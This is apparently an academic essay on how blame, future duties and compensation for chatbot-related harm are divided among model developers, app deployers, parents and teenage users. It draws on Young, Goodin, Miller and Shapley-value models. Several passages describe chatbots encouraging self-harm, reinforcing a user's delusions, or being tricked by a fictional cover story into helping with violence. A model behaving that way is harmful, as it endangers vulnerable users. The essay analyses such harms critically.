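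Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, describe a case on each side of this dilemma. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not notify the police, and in February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In September 2026 police in Florida arrested a woman who had told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office, after Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities. OpenAI's decision looks worse than Anthropic's because of the deaths in Canada. But people who know an outcome tend to think it was obvious beforehand, so a fair judgement of blame has to rest on what each company's staff could see when they decided.

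Cheon and colleagues treat conversations with a chatbot as private by default. They think a company should report one to the authorities only if there is a risk of serious harm, the judgement is grounded in facts or made in good faith, and, normally, there is an identifiable target. They examined 27 public documents from six large American AI companies and found that none disclosed the specific facts that would lead to a report. This makes blame harder to assign, because outsiders can't tell whether staff broke a sensible rule or followed a bad one.

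Cheon and colleagues distinguish reports to the police from alerts to guardians, chosen contacts or crisis services, which mainly lead to care. An alert to a parent is still a disclosure, and it could harm a teenager whose parent is the source of the distress. But the deployer in the invented case can't use privacy as an excuse. Its software had already read the conversation, so the teenager had lost some privacy without getting any help. A company that stores messages only on users' phones, and tells them so, has a much better excuse for not knowing, if it chose this design to protect them and not to avoid finding out.

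### The objection that suicide has many causes

Four American law academics make the opposing case in Techdirt's *Human Problems*. They point out that suicide has no single cause and that risk comes from a combination of factors such as childhood trauma, isolation, a breakup and poverty. Sewell Setzer III, the teenager in Voinea and colleagues' example, was 14 and had exchanged messages with a Character.AI chatbot on the evening he died. According to the complaint and press reports, he also had anxiety and depression, had withdrawn from teachers and classmates, and was badly short of sleep. The academics compare the present lawsuits to earlier panics over comic books, heavy metal and video games. Their deeper worry is that blaming technology is easy and lets everyone else avoid harder problems, such as underfunded school counselling and mental health care that people can't get.

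The argument that blaming technology distracts people is partly right, because a country that made every chatbot safe would still have suicidal teenagers, many of them waiting for a mental health appointment. But the argument is about where a society should direct its attention and money. A company could be to blame for its part in a death even if school counselling deserved ten times as much attention.

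A party that helped cause a harm is not cleared of blame just because the harm had many other causes. Suppose a pharmacist carelessly hands over the wrong medicine and the patient dies, though someone with a healthier heart would have survived. The pharmacist is still to blame, even though the weak heart was also a cause. If the pharmacist knew that many customers had weak hearts, we would expect more care. Companies that offer a sympathetic listener at any hour should likewise expect some users to be desperate. The academics concede that a harm might sometimes not have occurred without the service, and that technology companies should consider how to reduce harm. But they doubt that the connection is usually close enough for legal liability.

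The essay reports that, according to the complaint, the system had promptly halted earlier conversations in which Setzer raised suicide. This suggests that some safeguards worked, but also that the company had foreseen this kind of conversation and was able to intervene.

The comparison with comic books is weaker than it looks, for the reasons Voinea and colleagues give. Unlike a comic book, a chatbot can answer a user who writes about wanting to die, and the company behind it can change how it answers by the next day.

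The objection does succeed on a narrower point, that causation is hard to prove. In the invented case, we know that the model's encouragement contributed because the case was set up that way. In a real death, we can't observe what would have happened without the chatbot. There may be good evidence that a company was careless but much weaker evidence that its carelessness contributed to the death. Then it is fair to blame the company for exposing its users to a risk, while remaining unsure whether it is to blame for the death. The Techdirt essay rightly warns against inferring the second kind of blame from the first.

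### When users are to blame

Children can deserve some blame, and more as they grow older. A 15-year-old knows that lying is wrong. But a teenager who lies to get into an adult app expects adult material, not encouragement to self-harm. The lie is about as serious as sneaking into a film, and it would be very wrong to treat the injury as a fitting punishment for it.

People in a crisis or a delusion may be unable to weigh reasons normally. If a man attacks his neighbour because he believes the neighbour is about to kill him, he may deserve little blame, even though other people must stop him. He may deserve more blame if he knows from experience that long nights with a chatbot bring on his delusions and decides while he is well to start again, a little like a driver who gets drunk before driving. Lange describes how a chatbot can confirm and strengthen a vulnerable user's distorted beliefs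 over several weeks. A transcript showing this can be evidence both that the user deserves less blame and that the company is at fault.

Competent adults are entitled to take risks, and a company that respects them will sometimes let them do things that are bad for them. An adult who has read a clear warning and still spends every evening with a companion chatbot can't blame the deployer for all of the resulting loneliness. But people can accept only the risks they can see. Lange's slow drift is invisible to clever adults too, and Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) that chatbots typically give one confident answer and leave users to find out what is wrong with it. When an adult in despair has harmed only themselves, blame seems the wrong response, whatever part their choices played.

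Deliberate misuse is different. If a mentally well user pretends to be writing a thriller to get help with hurting someone, the user surely deserves most of the blame for the attack. The company may still deserve some, especially if it has known for a year that people use this cover story. It could then foresee the harm, much as a locksmith who teaches lock-picking to anyone who claims to be locked out could foresee a burglary.

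Companies often point to their terms of use, which may forbid minors to sign up or forbid anyone to discuss self-harm. OpenAI has argued in court that a user's misuse was to blame. But a breach of the terms shows only that the user broke a rule, often one they had never read, and not that the company took reasonable care. Hotels with swimming pools put up signs telling children not to swim alone, but they also build fences because they know some children will ignore the signs. A rule against discussing self-harm is an especially poor defence, since the people most likely to break it are the ones the company most needs to protect.

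### What parents could have known

Parents can be to blame for not knowing something, as John was for ignoring the sign, but it is hard to say what the warning sign would have been here. The teenager in the invented case had been in distress for weeks. An attentive parent might have noticed, and would then have had reason to ask questions and perhaps to see a doctor. But the parent could hardly have learned from the distress that a companion app was involved, because a withdrawn and tired teenager looks much the same with or without a chatbot.

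Parents would probably have understood the conversations if they had seen them. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* showed parents real exchanges between young people and companions, and the parents often rated them as risky as soon as self-harm or emotional dependence came up. Child psychology experts paid more attention to how often such exchanges happened and for how long, so the parents were, if anything, quicker to worry. But these parents were given an excerpt and asked about risk, which made the risk far easier to recognize than it would be for a parent at home.

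How much a parent is to blame therefore depends on details of what they knew and did. A parent who got an alert about self-harm and ignored it is seriously to blame. A parent who knew about the app, knew that it could send alerts and never got round to switching them on deserves some criticism, though many careful people leave default settings unchanged. A parent who had never heard of the app deserves very little blame.

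People without children may judge parents more harshly than other parents do. In *I don't Want You to Die* (2025), a study of children's companion robots, participants overwhelmingly put the basic responsibility on the company, for a failed financial plan, and on the developers, for not planning for the end of the product's life. When they considered parents, participants without children criticised the decision to buy the robot at all, while those who were parents talked about how hard it was to manage a child's relationship with it.

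### Parents and users as crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduces the idea of a moral crumple zone, which fits the safety driver in the Uber crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by shifting blame to the nearest human, who had only limited control over the system.

One of Elish's main examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot returned control to the crew, and the pilots responded wrongly amid the confusing alarms that followed. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, though one mentioned further down that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. Without claiming that the pilots did everything right, Elish argues that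 years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, and that the system then required them to take over at the worst possible moment.

A parent who receives an alert is in a somewhat similar position. The message may arrive at two in the morning, and the parent has to deal with the emergency immediately, with no history and no training. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. A deployer might similarly reason that its safety system has worked once the alert has gone out.

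The comparison has limits. Pilots are professionals who have agreed to do the job, while the parent in the invented case received no alert, so there was no handover. The teenager is even less like the pilots, having been injured by the system rather than running it. Elish also says that not every failure produces a crumple zone. Software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses, but the technicians were not blamed. They could not see the malfunction, and months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. A model that encourages self-harm is more like the Therac-25 than like an autopilot that switches off as designed. If families can get the transcripts, the blame may well fall on the company.

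Parents are more likely to become crumple zones as companies add parental controls. Once a control exists, a deployer can point to it after every injury and criticise parents for leaving it off, even if it is hard to find and seldom works. Parents can fairly bear some responsibility if a control gives them real power to help, but a bad control gives them responsibility without that power.

### Why blame does not have to add up

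Blaming the parents for harm caused by a chatbot need not reduce the company's blame, although arguments about these harms often assume that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide. Suppose that two nurses are each supposed to check a patient's allergies, and neither does. If either had checked, the patient would have been fine. The first nurse is no less careless because the second was careless too, and she would be no more careless if the second had been unable to check.

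One party's conduct can still affect another's blame by changing what the other party knew or controlled. If the deployer had told parents that it watched for signs of distress and would always contact them, a parent who relaxed would be less to blame because they had reasonably relied on that promise, not because the deployer's guilt left less blame for others. Similarly, a developer that hid bad test results from the deployer would give the deployer an excuse for trusting the model, but not for ignoring distress that the deployer's own software had detected.

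Compensation differs from blame because the shares have to add up to the whole cost. If the teenager's treatment costs $100,000, the family should recover that sum once, however many people were at fault, and each dollar one company pays reduces what the others owe. Even if both companies in the invented case were gravely to blame for the same injury, a court would still have to decide what fraction of the bill each should pay.

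## Philosophical argument: future duties and the capacity to prevent harm

If a court finds the deployer in the invented case at fault and orders it to pay for the teenager's treatment, the deployer might repair its alerts. Or it might close, and its users would move to other companion apps, some of which probably run on the same model. Blame discourages carelessness, but it comes after an injury. A developer or parent who was not at fault may also conclude they have nothing to do, even though the model still encourages self-harm in a few conversations.

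Blame also makes people defensive. Drawing on campaigns about factory conditions, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) observed in *Responsibility and Global Justice* that people who feel accused usually try to blame someone else or make excuses. Both are easy when many people contributed to a harm, because the others did contribute and nearly everyone was working under some constraint. A chatbot company has a further reason to be defensive, since a study of how its users are faring could be used as evidence against it.

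### Young: everyone who takes part

Young wanted to explain why shoppers might owe something to the people who sew their clothes. Sweatshop workers are often 13 or 14 years old, typically work 10 to 16 hours a day in peak season, and often earn far less than the legal minimum wage. Young blamed factory owners who break labour law for these conditions. But an owner may be close to bankruptcy and under pressure from an exporter, who is under pressure from a famous brand. The American retailer J.C. Penney had contracts with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Young thought that if one bad factory closed, two more would probably open somewhere else.

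The usual approach, which Young called the liability model, is to find the person or company whose voluntary and informed act caused the harm and hold only that party responsible. She proposed adding a "social connection model", in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust social process shares responsibility for changing it, even if nobody can trace a particular worker's injury to a particular shopper. This responsibility mainly concerns the future, and people can meet it only by acting together, because one shopper's boycott won't change the process. Young included the workers themselves among those responsible, since they have the strongest interest in better conditions and useful knowledge of the factories.

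When people look for someone to hold liable, they usually take normal practice for granted and search for a departure from it. Young wanted them to question normal practice itself. Suppose most companion apps accept whatever birth date a user types, and most companies judge their apps by how long people stay on them. If a deployer does both, a court that compares it with its competitors might find no fault, even though these practices are a large part of the danger.

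Young wrote about structural injustice, which she said exists when social processes put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving other people power or wealth. An injury to one teenager does not meet that definition. Whether the situation of teenagers who use companion apps meets it depends partly on how common serious harm is. Her practical advice may still be useful if the harm is rare, because one company acting alone can't change an industry's customs.

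A review of Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* describes four things she thought people should consider when deciding how to act on a shared responsibility. *Power* is a party's influence over the process, and here the two companies have most of it. *Privilege* is how easily a party can change its habits. An adult who chats happily with a companion and would need two minutes for an age check is privileged in this sense. *Interest* is a party's stake in change, which is greatest for the people at risk and their families. *Collective ability* is a party's ability to organise with others. One parent acting alone has almost no influence on an AI company, but in September 2025 bereaved parents testified before a US Senate committee.

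Within these guidelines, people have some discretion over how much to do and how, though others may criticise them for doing too little. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (Gunnemyr, 2020) compares this to a parent's responsibility for making sure a child learns to swim, which the parent can largely choose how and when to meet.

Gunnemyr, however, rejects Young's view that only people who take part in an unjust process have this responsibility. A passer-by can have a duty to save a drowning child even if they had nothing to do with the child falling in. Similarly, a school nurse who has never used a chatbot may be the adult best placed to notice that a pupil is in trouble. Gunnemyr suspects that taking part seems important only because most people who take part also have some other connection to the harm. They may keep it going, deserve blame for it, benefit from it, have ties to the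 victims, or be able to do something about it. That seems right, because it explains why the nurse has a duty and why an engineer at the developer has a stronger one than someone who once used its model to write a cover letter.

### Goodin: people who depend on what others do

Robert Goodin, another political philosopher, argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), summarised in *The Vulnerability Principle*, that people acquire special responsibilities to protect others to the extent that those others are vulnerable to their actions and choices. In this sense, a person is always vulnerable to a particular party and to a particular harm. The teenager in the invented case is vulnerable to the developer because of how the model replies to talk of self-harm, to the deployer because it decides whether anyone else hears about the distress, and to the parent because a 15-year-old can seldom arrange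 medical care alone. Each of them therefore owes the teenager something different. If the user were a man with a delusion about his neighbour, the neighbour would be vulnerable to the deployer's choices even if she had never heard of the app, and the deployer would owe her some protection too.

These duties do not depend on a promise. In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (1985), Goodin argues that even our special duties to friends and clients come from their vulnerability to us, not from any commitment we made. A deployer therefore can't remove its duty by writing in its terms of use that the companion is only entertainment. *Professional Responsibilities* describes how Goodin applies the same idea to doctors and lawyers, whose clients are vulnerable to their decisions. The professional's duty to a client is a useful model for adult users, who have no parent to look after them. A 35-year-old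 who confides in a companion every night depends on the deployer in a way that someone who uses the same app for recipes does not.

People can have different duties toward the same person in need. Goodin thought the crucial factor was "your special ability to help". When a passenger on a plane stops breathing, the duty to attempt resuscitation falls on a nurse on board before it falls on a passenger who never learned how.

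Goodin also distinguishes a duty to perform a particular act from a responsibility to see to it that something happens. To see to it that a dog gets fed, you must make sure there is some arrangement for feeding it, check now and then that the arrangement still works, and change it if it doesn't. In the invented case, the deployer did its duty if all it had to do was build an alert feature. But it failed if it was responsible for seeing to it that some capable person learned of a child's distress. Even sending the alert would not have met that responsibility unless the deployer had also checked whether anyone was receiving alerts.

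Under Goodin's principle, a deployer that tried to shed its duties by banning anyone who mentions self-harm would still have a duty to users who rely on the companion. Once banned, they are no longer vulnerable to its product, but they are vulnerable to the ban itself. The deployer would at least have to help them find other support before cutting them off.

### Miller and the capacity principle

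David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, asked in "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001) who should put a bad situation right. He called the special obligation to do so remedial responsibility. When a model that encourages self-harm is still on sale, putting the situation right includes protecting other teenagers as well as caring for the one already injured.

Miller's theory assigns responsibility according to a party's connections to the victim. According to Dzah, Miller's 2007 book *National Responsibility and Global Justice* uses six equally weighted factors that we should consider together. A party may have caused the suffering, be morally to blame for it, have brought it about through its own choices (which is possible without blame), have benefited, belong to the same community as the victim, or have the capacity to help. In the invented case, the deployer has nearly all these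 connections, assuming it made money from the nightly conversations. The parent is connected mainly by family and the capacity to help. Such a list is useful when the guilty party has gone bankrupt, because somebody else will usually still have a connection to the victim.

Capacity can also serve as a rule by itself. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, gives Miller's capacity principle that we ought to assign remedial responsibilities "according to the capacity of each agent to discharge them". Under this principle, the best swimmer on the beach should go in after the drowning child. Miller himself saw a problem, which is that the principle combines how effectively someone can help with how great a burden helping would be. The strongest swimmer may be terrified of the water, while someone slightly weaker could make the rescue with much less distress. We must weigh these two factors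 against each other before we can say who has the most capacity.

Ballivian replies that capacity does not include cost. Suppose two people can save the child equally well, but one is in a swimsuit and the other would ruin her work clothes. They have the same capacity and, he thinks, equally strong obligations. He is surely right about what "capacity" means, and the distinction is useful when dealing with companies, which might otherwise say they can't do something when they mean it would be expensive. But cost still matters when we choose between several capable parties, and most people would think it sensible for the person in the swimsuit to go.

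People often use "capacity" to cover four things that are worth separating for chatbots: what a party knows, what it can technically do, how burdensome acting would be, and whether it can pay to repair the harm. Different parties have different combinations of these.

The deployer can know what the teenager wrote tonight. The developer may know from its tests how often the model responds badly in thousands of similar conversations. The parent may know that the teenager has stopped eating dinner with the family. None of them has all of this information, so part of each party's duty is to pass on what it knows.

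Technical power is more concentrated. Only the developer can retrain the model, while the deployer controls the persona, the sign-up page and the alerts. The parent can take away the phone, which is crude but works at any hour. One repair to the alert system would protect every child on the app, while every family would have to pay separately for constant supervision at home. Economists who study law call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider". A different party may be able to pay for the harm, because the people who know exactly what went wrong may not have the money for a week in hospital.

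Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, proposes a similar standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking flights with little human supervision. Kolt doubts that culpability should be the main basis for liability, because the companies that design and operate an agent could say that it acted on its own. He would instead consider each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. This would involve examining what information the party had, such as safety test results, whether it could alter the agent's design or operation, and what technical skill and money it could draw on.

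Most of this applies to companion chatbots, since the same kinds of companies are involved. But Kolt's two criteria can favour different parties. Suppose two people run a companion app using a model rented from a company worth billions. They wrote the persona and could have prevented the harm, but they can't pay $100,000 for treatment. The developer can pay but may never have seen the persona. Control seems the better basis for a duty to prevent harm, because money doesn't enable the developer to fix something it can't see. Ability to pay matters for compensating the family, and a legislature could address that by requiring small deployers to buy insurance. The firm that had control would then also have the means to repair the damage.

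### Problems with assigning duties by capacity

Under the capacity principle, capable people may have to make up for others' failures, as when a parent sits up at night because the deployer neglected its alerts. This can seem unfair, but a child in danger can't wait for the adults to settle who was at fault. In a later article, *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, Miller argues that a victim has a right to rescue from someone who can provide it without much sacrifice. He even thinks that a bystander who can't swim may threaten to throw a strong swimmer's expensive camera into the sea if the swimmer refuses to help.

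Miller limits this duty to people who meet the victim face to face, or nearly so, and to rescues that demand little of the rescuer compared with the harm prevented. It fits a parent in the next room much better than an engineer a thousand miles away. The companies, unlike a chance bystander, have duties for other reasons, because they made the product, offered it to the teenager and presumably earned money from it. The charge of unfairness is strongest for parents, who may have to spend months making up for a product they did not design. They should still do so for the child's sake, but they have a complaint against the company and perhaps a claim for compensation.

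In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks makes a related criticism of Miller: states that caused suffering abroad and are morally to blame for it may escape the duty to remedy it. One way to avoid this is to have those most able to help act first and those to blame eventually pay. Brooks adds that no international mechanism holds the guilty states to account. Families in most countries can at least go to court, though lawsuits are slow and expensive and many parents will never bring one.

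A more serious problem is that a rule based on capacity could reward people for being unable to prevent harm. Kolt quotes a legal scholar's warning that if liability depended on how much control a company had over its AI, operators could avoid it "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". The deployer could delete its monitoring software and then say truthfully that it knew nothing about the teenager. A careful competitor that built alerts would take on duties that an app without alerts would not have, and could fail at them. Parents might also learn to avoid asking questions.

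To prevent this, we should judge parties by the capacity they could have acquired with reasonable effort. Kolt points to a rule in American agency law, which governs people who act on another's behalf. The rule makes the person in charge liable for harm caused by carelessness in selecting, training or supervising the agent. Under a similar rule for AI, a company's failure to supervise its system would itself be a breach of duty. People would still dispute what counts as reasonable effort, and it should differ greatly between a company with a million users and a parent with two jobs.

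Critics of Young have a different worry, that her model could obscure the guilt of wrongdoers. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* argues that it leads us to downplay the American people's culpability for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the Iraq war. Young did not intend this. She wrote that she did not aim "to replace or reject the liability model", and that thugs who beat workers are guilty of crimes, whatever responsibilities other people have. The two models are consistent in theory, but in practice a deployer with a bad safety record would welcome the claim that society as a whole must do better. Anyone who speaks of shared responsibility for chatbot harm should therefore also say plainly which company did what.

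Sharing a duty can also lead each party to leave it to the others. *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (Claims Journal, 2026), a commentary on excessive chatbot use, complains that "everybody assumes it is someone else's problem". Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, argues that Young's model is less realistic and less socially effective than it appears. Young's emphasis on discretion makes neglect of shared duties especially likely. Discretion suits a shopper deciding which campaign to join, but if every company could decide for itself whether to send alerts, many would probably leave it to someone else.

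The duty to rescue should be divided before anyone needs rescuing. Miller argues that when several people could rescue a victim, they hold the duty together until a fair procedure assigns each of them a share, which each must then carry out. Beaches hire lifeguards so that this duty is assigned in advance. A swimmer who sees a lifeguard on duty can reasonably leave a rescue to the lifeguard, provided the lifeguard is alert.

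### What parents owe their children

Parents make no agreement with a newborn, and Goodin thinks their duties come from the child's helplessness, as *Parental Responsibility* explains. Someone has to look after a baby, and each society decides who, usually choosing the biological parents. *Parental Responsibility* adds that parents can delegate much of the work to a babysitter or teacher but must still make sure that person is competent.

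A parent who lets a companion app keep a child company has a duty to find out what the app is like, similar to the duty to check a babysitter. Parents can meet a babysitter, call the last family she worked for and come home early, but trying an app for an evening may not show them how its model responds to a child who has been in despair for a month. Their duty extends only to what an ordinary person can discover, and a company that conceals its test results makes that duty harder to meet.

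Parents also have limited time. Suppose a teenager and a companion chatbot exchange 300 messages a day, and a parent needs ten seconds to read and think about each one. That comes to 50 minutes a day for one child on one app, which few parents could keep up. A more realistic duty might include knowing which apps a child uses, turning on the alerts that exist, and responding quickly when one arrives.

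CIPPIC's *Digital Companions, Real Consequences* (2025), an opinion piece from a Canadian technology-law clinic, adds that parents should set limits, explain how chatbots differ from people, and look out for withdrawal from friends or falling marks. This advice is sensible and needs no technical skill, though only some parents will know enough about chatbots to explain the difference well. Schools can help by teaching it to everyone. A parent who notices the signs doesn't have to work out whether the chatbot caused them before asking the child what is wrong and, if the answer is alarming, calling a doctor.

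Privacy sets another limit, which becomes stricter as the child grows. If parents' duties come from a child's vulnerability, the duties should shrink as the child becomes more able to manage alone. A parent can reasonably read everything an eight-year-old types to a chatbot, or forbid the app. A 15-year-old may be using one to think about a first relationship, a loss of faith or an argument with the parents themselves, and reading all of it would be much like reading a diary. It might also be dangerous, because a teenager who discovers the surveillance can move to an app the parent has never heard of. An alert that warns the parent of signs of serious danger, without including the conversation, protects teenagers and intrudes less on their privacy. Parents would need deployers to offer such an alert, because they can't build it themselves.

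Some children have no parent who can do any of this. The parent may be dead, in prison or too ill, or may be the person the child is afraid of. Goodin (1988), in *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?*, argues that special duties are a way of dividing up general ones. States look after their own citizens because this is usually efficient, but refugees have no state to protect them, so other states must help. By the same reasoning, everyone has some duty to protect children, and society gives most of the work to parents. When parents fail, the duty returns to the rest of society, which must give it to someone else, such as a relative, a school or a child-protection agency.

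A deployer should therefore not build a safety system that sends every warning to a parent. If a teenager has told the companion that her stepfather hits her, an alert to the family's phone could get her hurt. Teenagers could name another trusted adult when they sign up, and trained staff could contact a crisis service when no safe adult is available. The staff would sometimes make mistakes. Many teenagers write that their father will kill them when they mean that he will be annoyed, and software is likely to miss the difference in some cases. Contacting a crisis worker first in doubtful cases would avoid both accusing an innocent parent and warning a violent one.

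### Whether talk of personal duty helps the companies

One objection to discussing parents' and users' duties at all is political. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that public criticism of individuals' use of AI takes the pressure off companies and governments. Their examples include the companion apps Character.AI, which reminds users that the AI is not a real person, and Replika, which warns that its AI "is not equipped to give advice". Maitra and colleagues accept that such notices may be sensible, but they think that if an app is misleading enough to need a warning, people should ask why teenagers can use it so freely.

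They also respond to the obvious objection that responsibility could be both individual and collective. Citing studies of how people discuss climate change, they argue that public debate has limited room, so stories about personal choices tend to crowd out stories about laws and industries. This is plausible, but chatbots may differ from the climate. A parent who answers an alert may save a child, whereas one person's plastic bottle has no measurable effect on global temperatures, so it is useful to tell parents that their actions matter. The risk of crowding out other stories is greater when the message comes from a company, particularly one that has just lost a child's trust and wants to draw attention away from that.

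CIPPIC argues for shared roles by comparing AI safety to seat belts. Governments require seat belts, manufacturers install them, and parents and teachers show children how to use them. CIPPIC gives AI developers the largest role because they design the products, profit from them and are best placed to foresee the harm.

The seat belt is a good example of shared responsibility partly because the parents' share is so small. Buckling a child in takes a few seconds, and a parent can see whether it is done. Belts work in much the same way in every car, and engineers have tested them in crashes. Parental controls for chatbots could be in a different place in every app, and a parent can't tell by looking whether they would detect a crisis. A parent who refuses to buckle a child in deserves blame because the manufacturer and the government have already done the difficult part. On this analogy, parents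 should have firm duties to use chatbot safeguards once those safeguards are simple, standard and tested, but until then the greater duty is to create them.

The Claims Journal commentary reaches a similar view from the history of tobacco and alcohol. It argues that users should try to control their own habits, but that appeals to moderation have not been enough with other addictive products, and society also relies on age limits and advertising rules. It gives technology companies the most important role because they hold the data on how people use their products and profit from heavy use.

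### Backup duties in the invented case

Every party will sometimes fail, so a good division of duties includes a plan for failure. Miller holds that when some rescuers do not do their share, the others have a reason, and sometimes a humanitarian duty, to do more. He thinks justice does not require them to, so relying on their goodwill is risky. Companies and regulators can assign the extra work in advance. For example, if a parent has not acknowledged an urgent alert within fifteen minutes, the deployer could contact a second adult or a crisis service.

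Backups can make people careless. A deployer that expects the developer to catch its mistakes may test less, and a parent who knows about the crisis service may leave the phone downstairs. The party that failed should therefore remain answerable for the failure, and a company should also pay for whatever others did in its place. Neither adults nor companies should rely on a distressed child to make up for their failures.

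The table applies blame, prospective duty and capacity to the invented case. The prospective duties are those that each party has from now on.

| Party | Blame for that night | Prospective duty | Capacity to prevent or repair harm | Backup if this party fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Depends on what it knew or should have found by testing | Test long conversations about self-harm, correct the model, and tell deployers about remaining dangers | Can retrain the model and probably pay for repair, but may not see the persona | The deployer limits or stops its use of the model, and a regulator can order changes |
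| Deployer | Serious: it accepted the false age, wrote the persona, and sent no alert after detecting distress | Check ages better, change the persona, and see to it that a safe and capable person learns of a crisis | Can see conversations and change the app quickly, but may lack money if it is small | The developer suspends the app's access to the model, and an insurer pays the family |
| Parent | Little, unless the parent knew of the app or the danger and ignored it | Talk with the teenager, turn on alerts, respond to them, and arrange care | Knows the teenager and can be there in person, but cannot inspect or repair the product | Another trusted adult, a crisis service or a child-protection agency takes over |
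| Teenager | Slight for lying about their age, none for being in distress | Be honest about age, and tell someone when able to | Can close the app or ask for help, but much less easily in a crisis | The deployer and the parent act without waiting for the teenager to ask |

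## Formal models for dividing responsibility

Words like "serious" and "slight" may be enough to judge the parties in the invented case, but a court that has to divide a $100,000 bill needs numbers. Computer scientists have developed ways to measure how much each failure contributed to a harm that has already happened. Economists usually ask instead which rule would keep the total cost of accidents and precautions lowest.

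The computer scientists' methods need a formula for when the injury happens. A simple one for the invented case is that it happens if the model encourages self-harm AND (the deployer sends no alert OR the parent would not respond to one). All three conditions held that night. A model that did not encourage self-harm would have been enough to prevent the injury, but an alert would have prevented it only if the parent had also responded.

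### How close each failure came to deciding the outcome

Under the but-for test, neither the missing alert nor the parent's unreadiness is a cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a looser test. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it after certain other facts were changed. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters has degree 1, since any of them could have reversed the result by switching their vote. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people must switch before one vote matters, so each supporter has degree 1/6.

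In the invented case, the model's failure has degree 1 because correcting it alone would have changed the outcome. The missing alert and the parent's failure to respond each have degree 1/2, because correcting either one would have changed the outcome only if the other had been corrected too.

These degrees can correctly add up to 2 because each measures how close a failure came to deciding the outcome, not a share of the responsibility. Several failures can be decisive at once, so the two nurses who neglected to check a patient's allergies would each have degree 1. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

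The measure is crude in some ways. The only voter in a 1–0 election has degree 1, and so does each of the winner's hundred voters in a 100–99 election, though most people would feel less responsible as one of a hundred. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls this "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions alternatives, such as halving the degree for every change needed. Halving would not change the numbers in the invented case.

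### Shares that add up to one

Dividing a bill requires shares that add up to the whole. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from joint work. For every order in which the three failures could occur, we attribute the injury to whichever failure completes a set that is enough to cause it.

| Imagined order of failures | Failure that completes the set |
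|---|---|
| Model, alert, parent | Alert |
| Model, parent, alert | Parent |
| Alert, model, parent | Model |
| Alert, parent, model | Model |
| Parent, model, alert | Model |
| Parent, alert, model | Model |

The model's failure completes the set in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. The alert and the parent get 1/6 each. The values add up to one because exactly one failure completes the set in each order. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that the Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, meaning what each party adds to those already counted.

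*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) distinguishes responsibility as cause from responsibility as capacity, and uses the Shapley value to divide each. Similarly, we can calculate shares here from which repairs would have prevented the injury instead of which failures were enough to cause it. The shares are still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) argue for dividing blame by the Shapley value because it is the only method that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the whole group's blame, renaming the parties must change nothing, and a party that contributes more to the blame of every possible group must not get a smaller share.

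The most doubtful requirement is that the shares add up to the total. Friedenberg and Halpern mention a 1968 argument by the philosopher David Cooper, who compared a group's wrong to a stew whose flavour comes from the way its ingredients combine. Nobody can say how much of the flavour comes from the carrots. If Cooper is right, blame may not always be divisible, but a court still has to decide how much each party pays. The Shapley value therefore seems better suited to compensation than to blame.

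### Who goes into the formula

Halpern stresses that there may not be a right model. If a model of someone's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, nobody using it can conclude that smoking was a cause.

The formula for the invented case has no variable for the teenager, though the injury would not have happened if the teenager had not confided in the app. If we add confiding in the app as another necessary condition, the teenager's degree of responsibility is 1, and the Shapley values become 5/12 for the teenager, 5/12 for the model, and 1/12 each for the alert and the parent. A distressed 15-year-old would then bear as large a share as the company that trained the model. The arithmetic is correct, but charging the teenager 5/12 of the cost of treatment would be appalling.

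Leaving the teenager out of the model is a moral choice that the mathematics doesn't require. The reasons are that the teenager was young, in distress and unable to foresee the injury. None of these reasons applies to a mentally well adult who tricks a chatbot into helping with an attack, so in that case the model should include the user.

The formula also understates the deployer's responsibility. The 1/6 share accounts only for the missing alert, not for the persona or the sign-up page that accepted a false age.

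The shares also depend on how we count the parties. Suppose one company both trained the model and ran the app. If we count its two failures separately, their shares add up to 5/6 and the parent's share is 1/6. If we count the company as a single party, its share is 1 and the parent's is 0, even though the parent's conduct hasn't changed, because the company's failures were enough to cause the injury whatever the parent did. Anyone who presents such numbers in court should have to defend the formula behind them.

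### Blame when the facts are uncertain

These calculations assume that everyone knows what happened and how the parts affected one another. People acting at the time knew much less. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given their beliefs. To calculate it, we multiply the degree of responsibility in each possible situation by that situation's probability and add the results.

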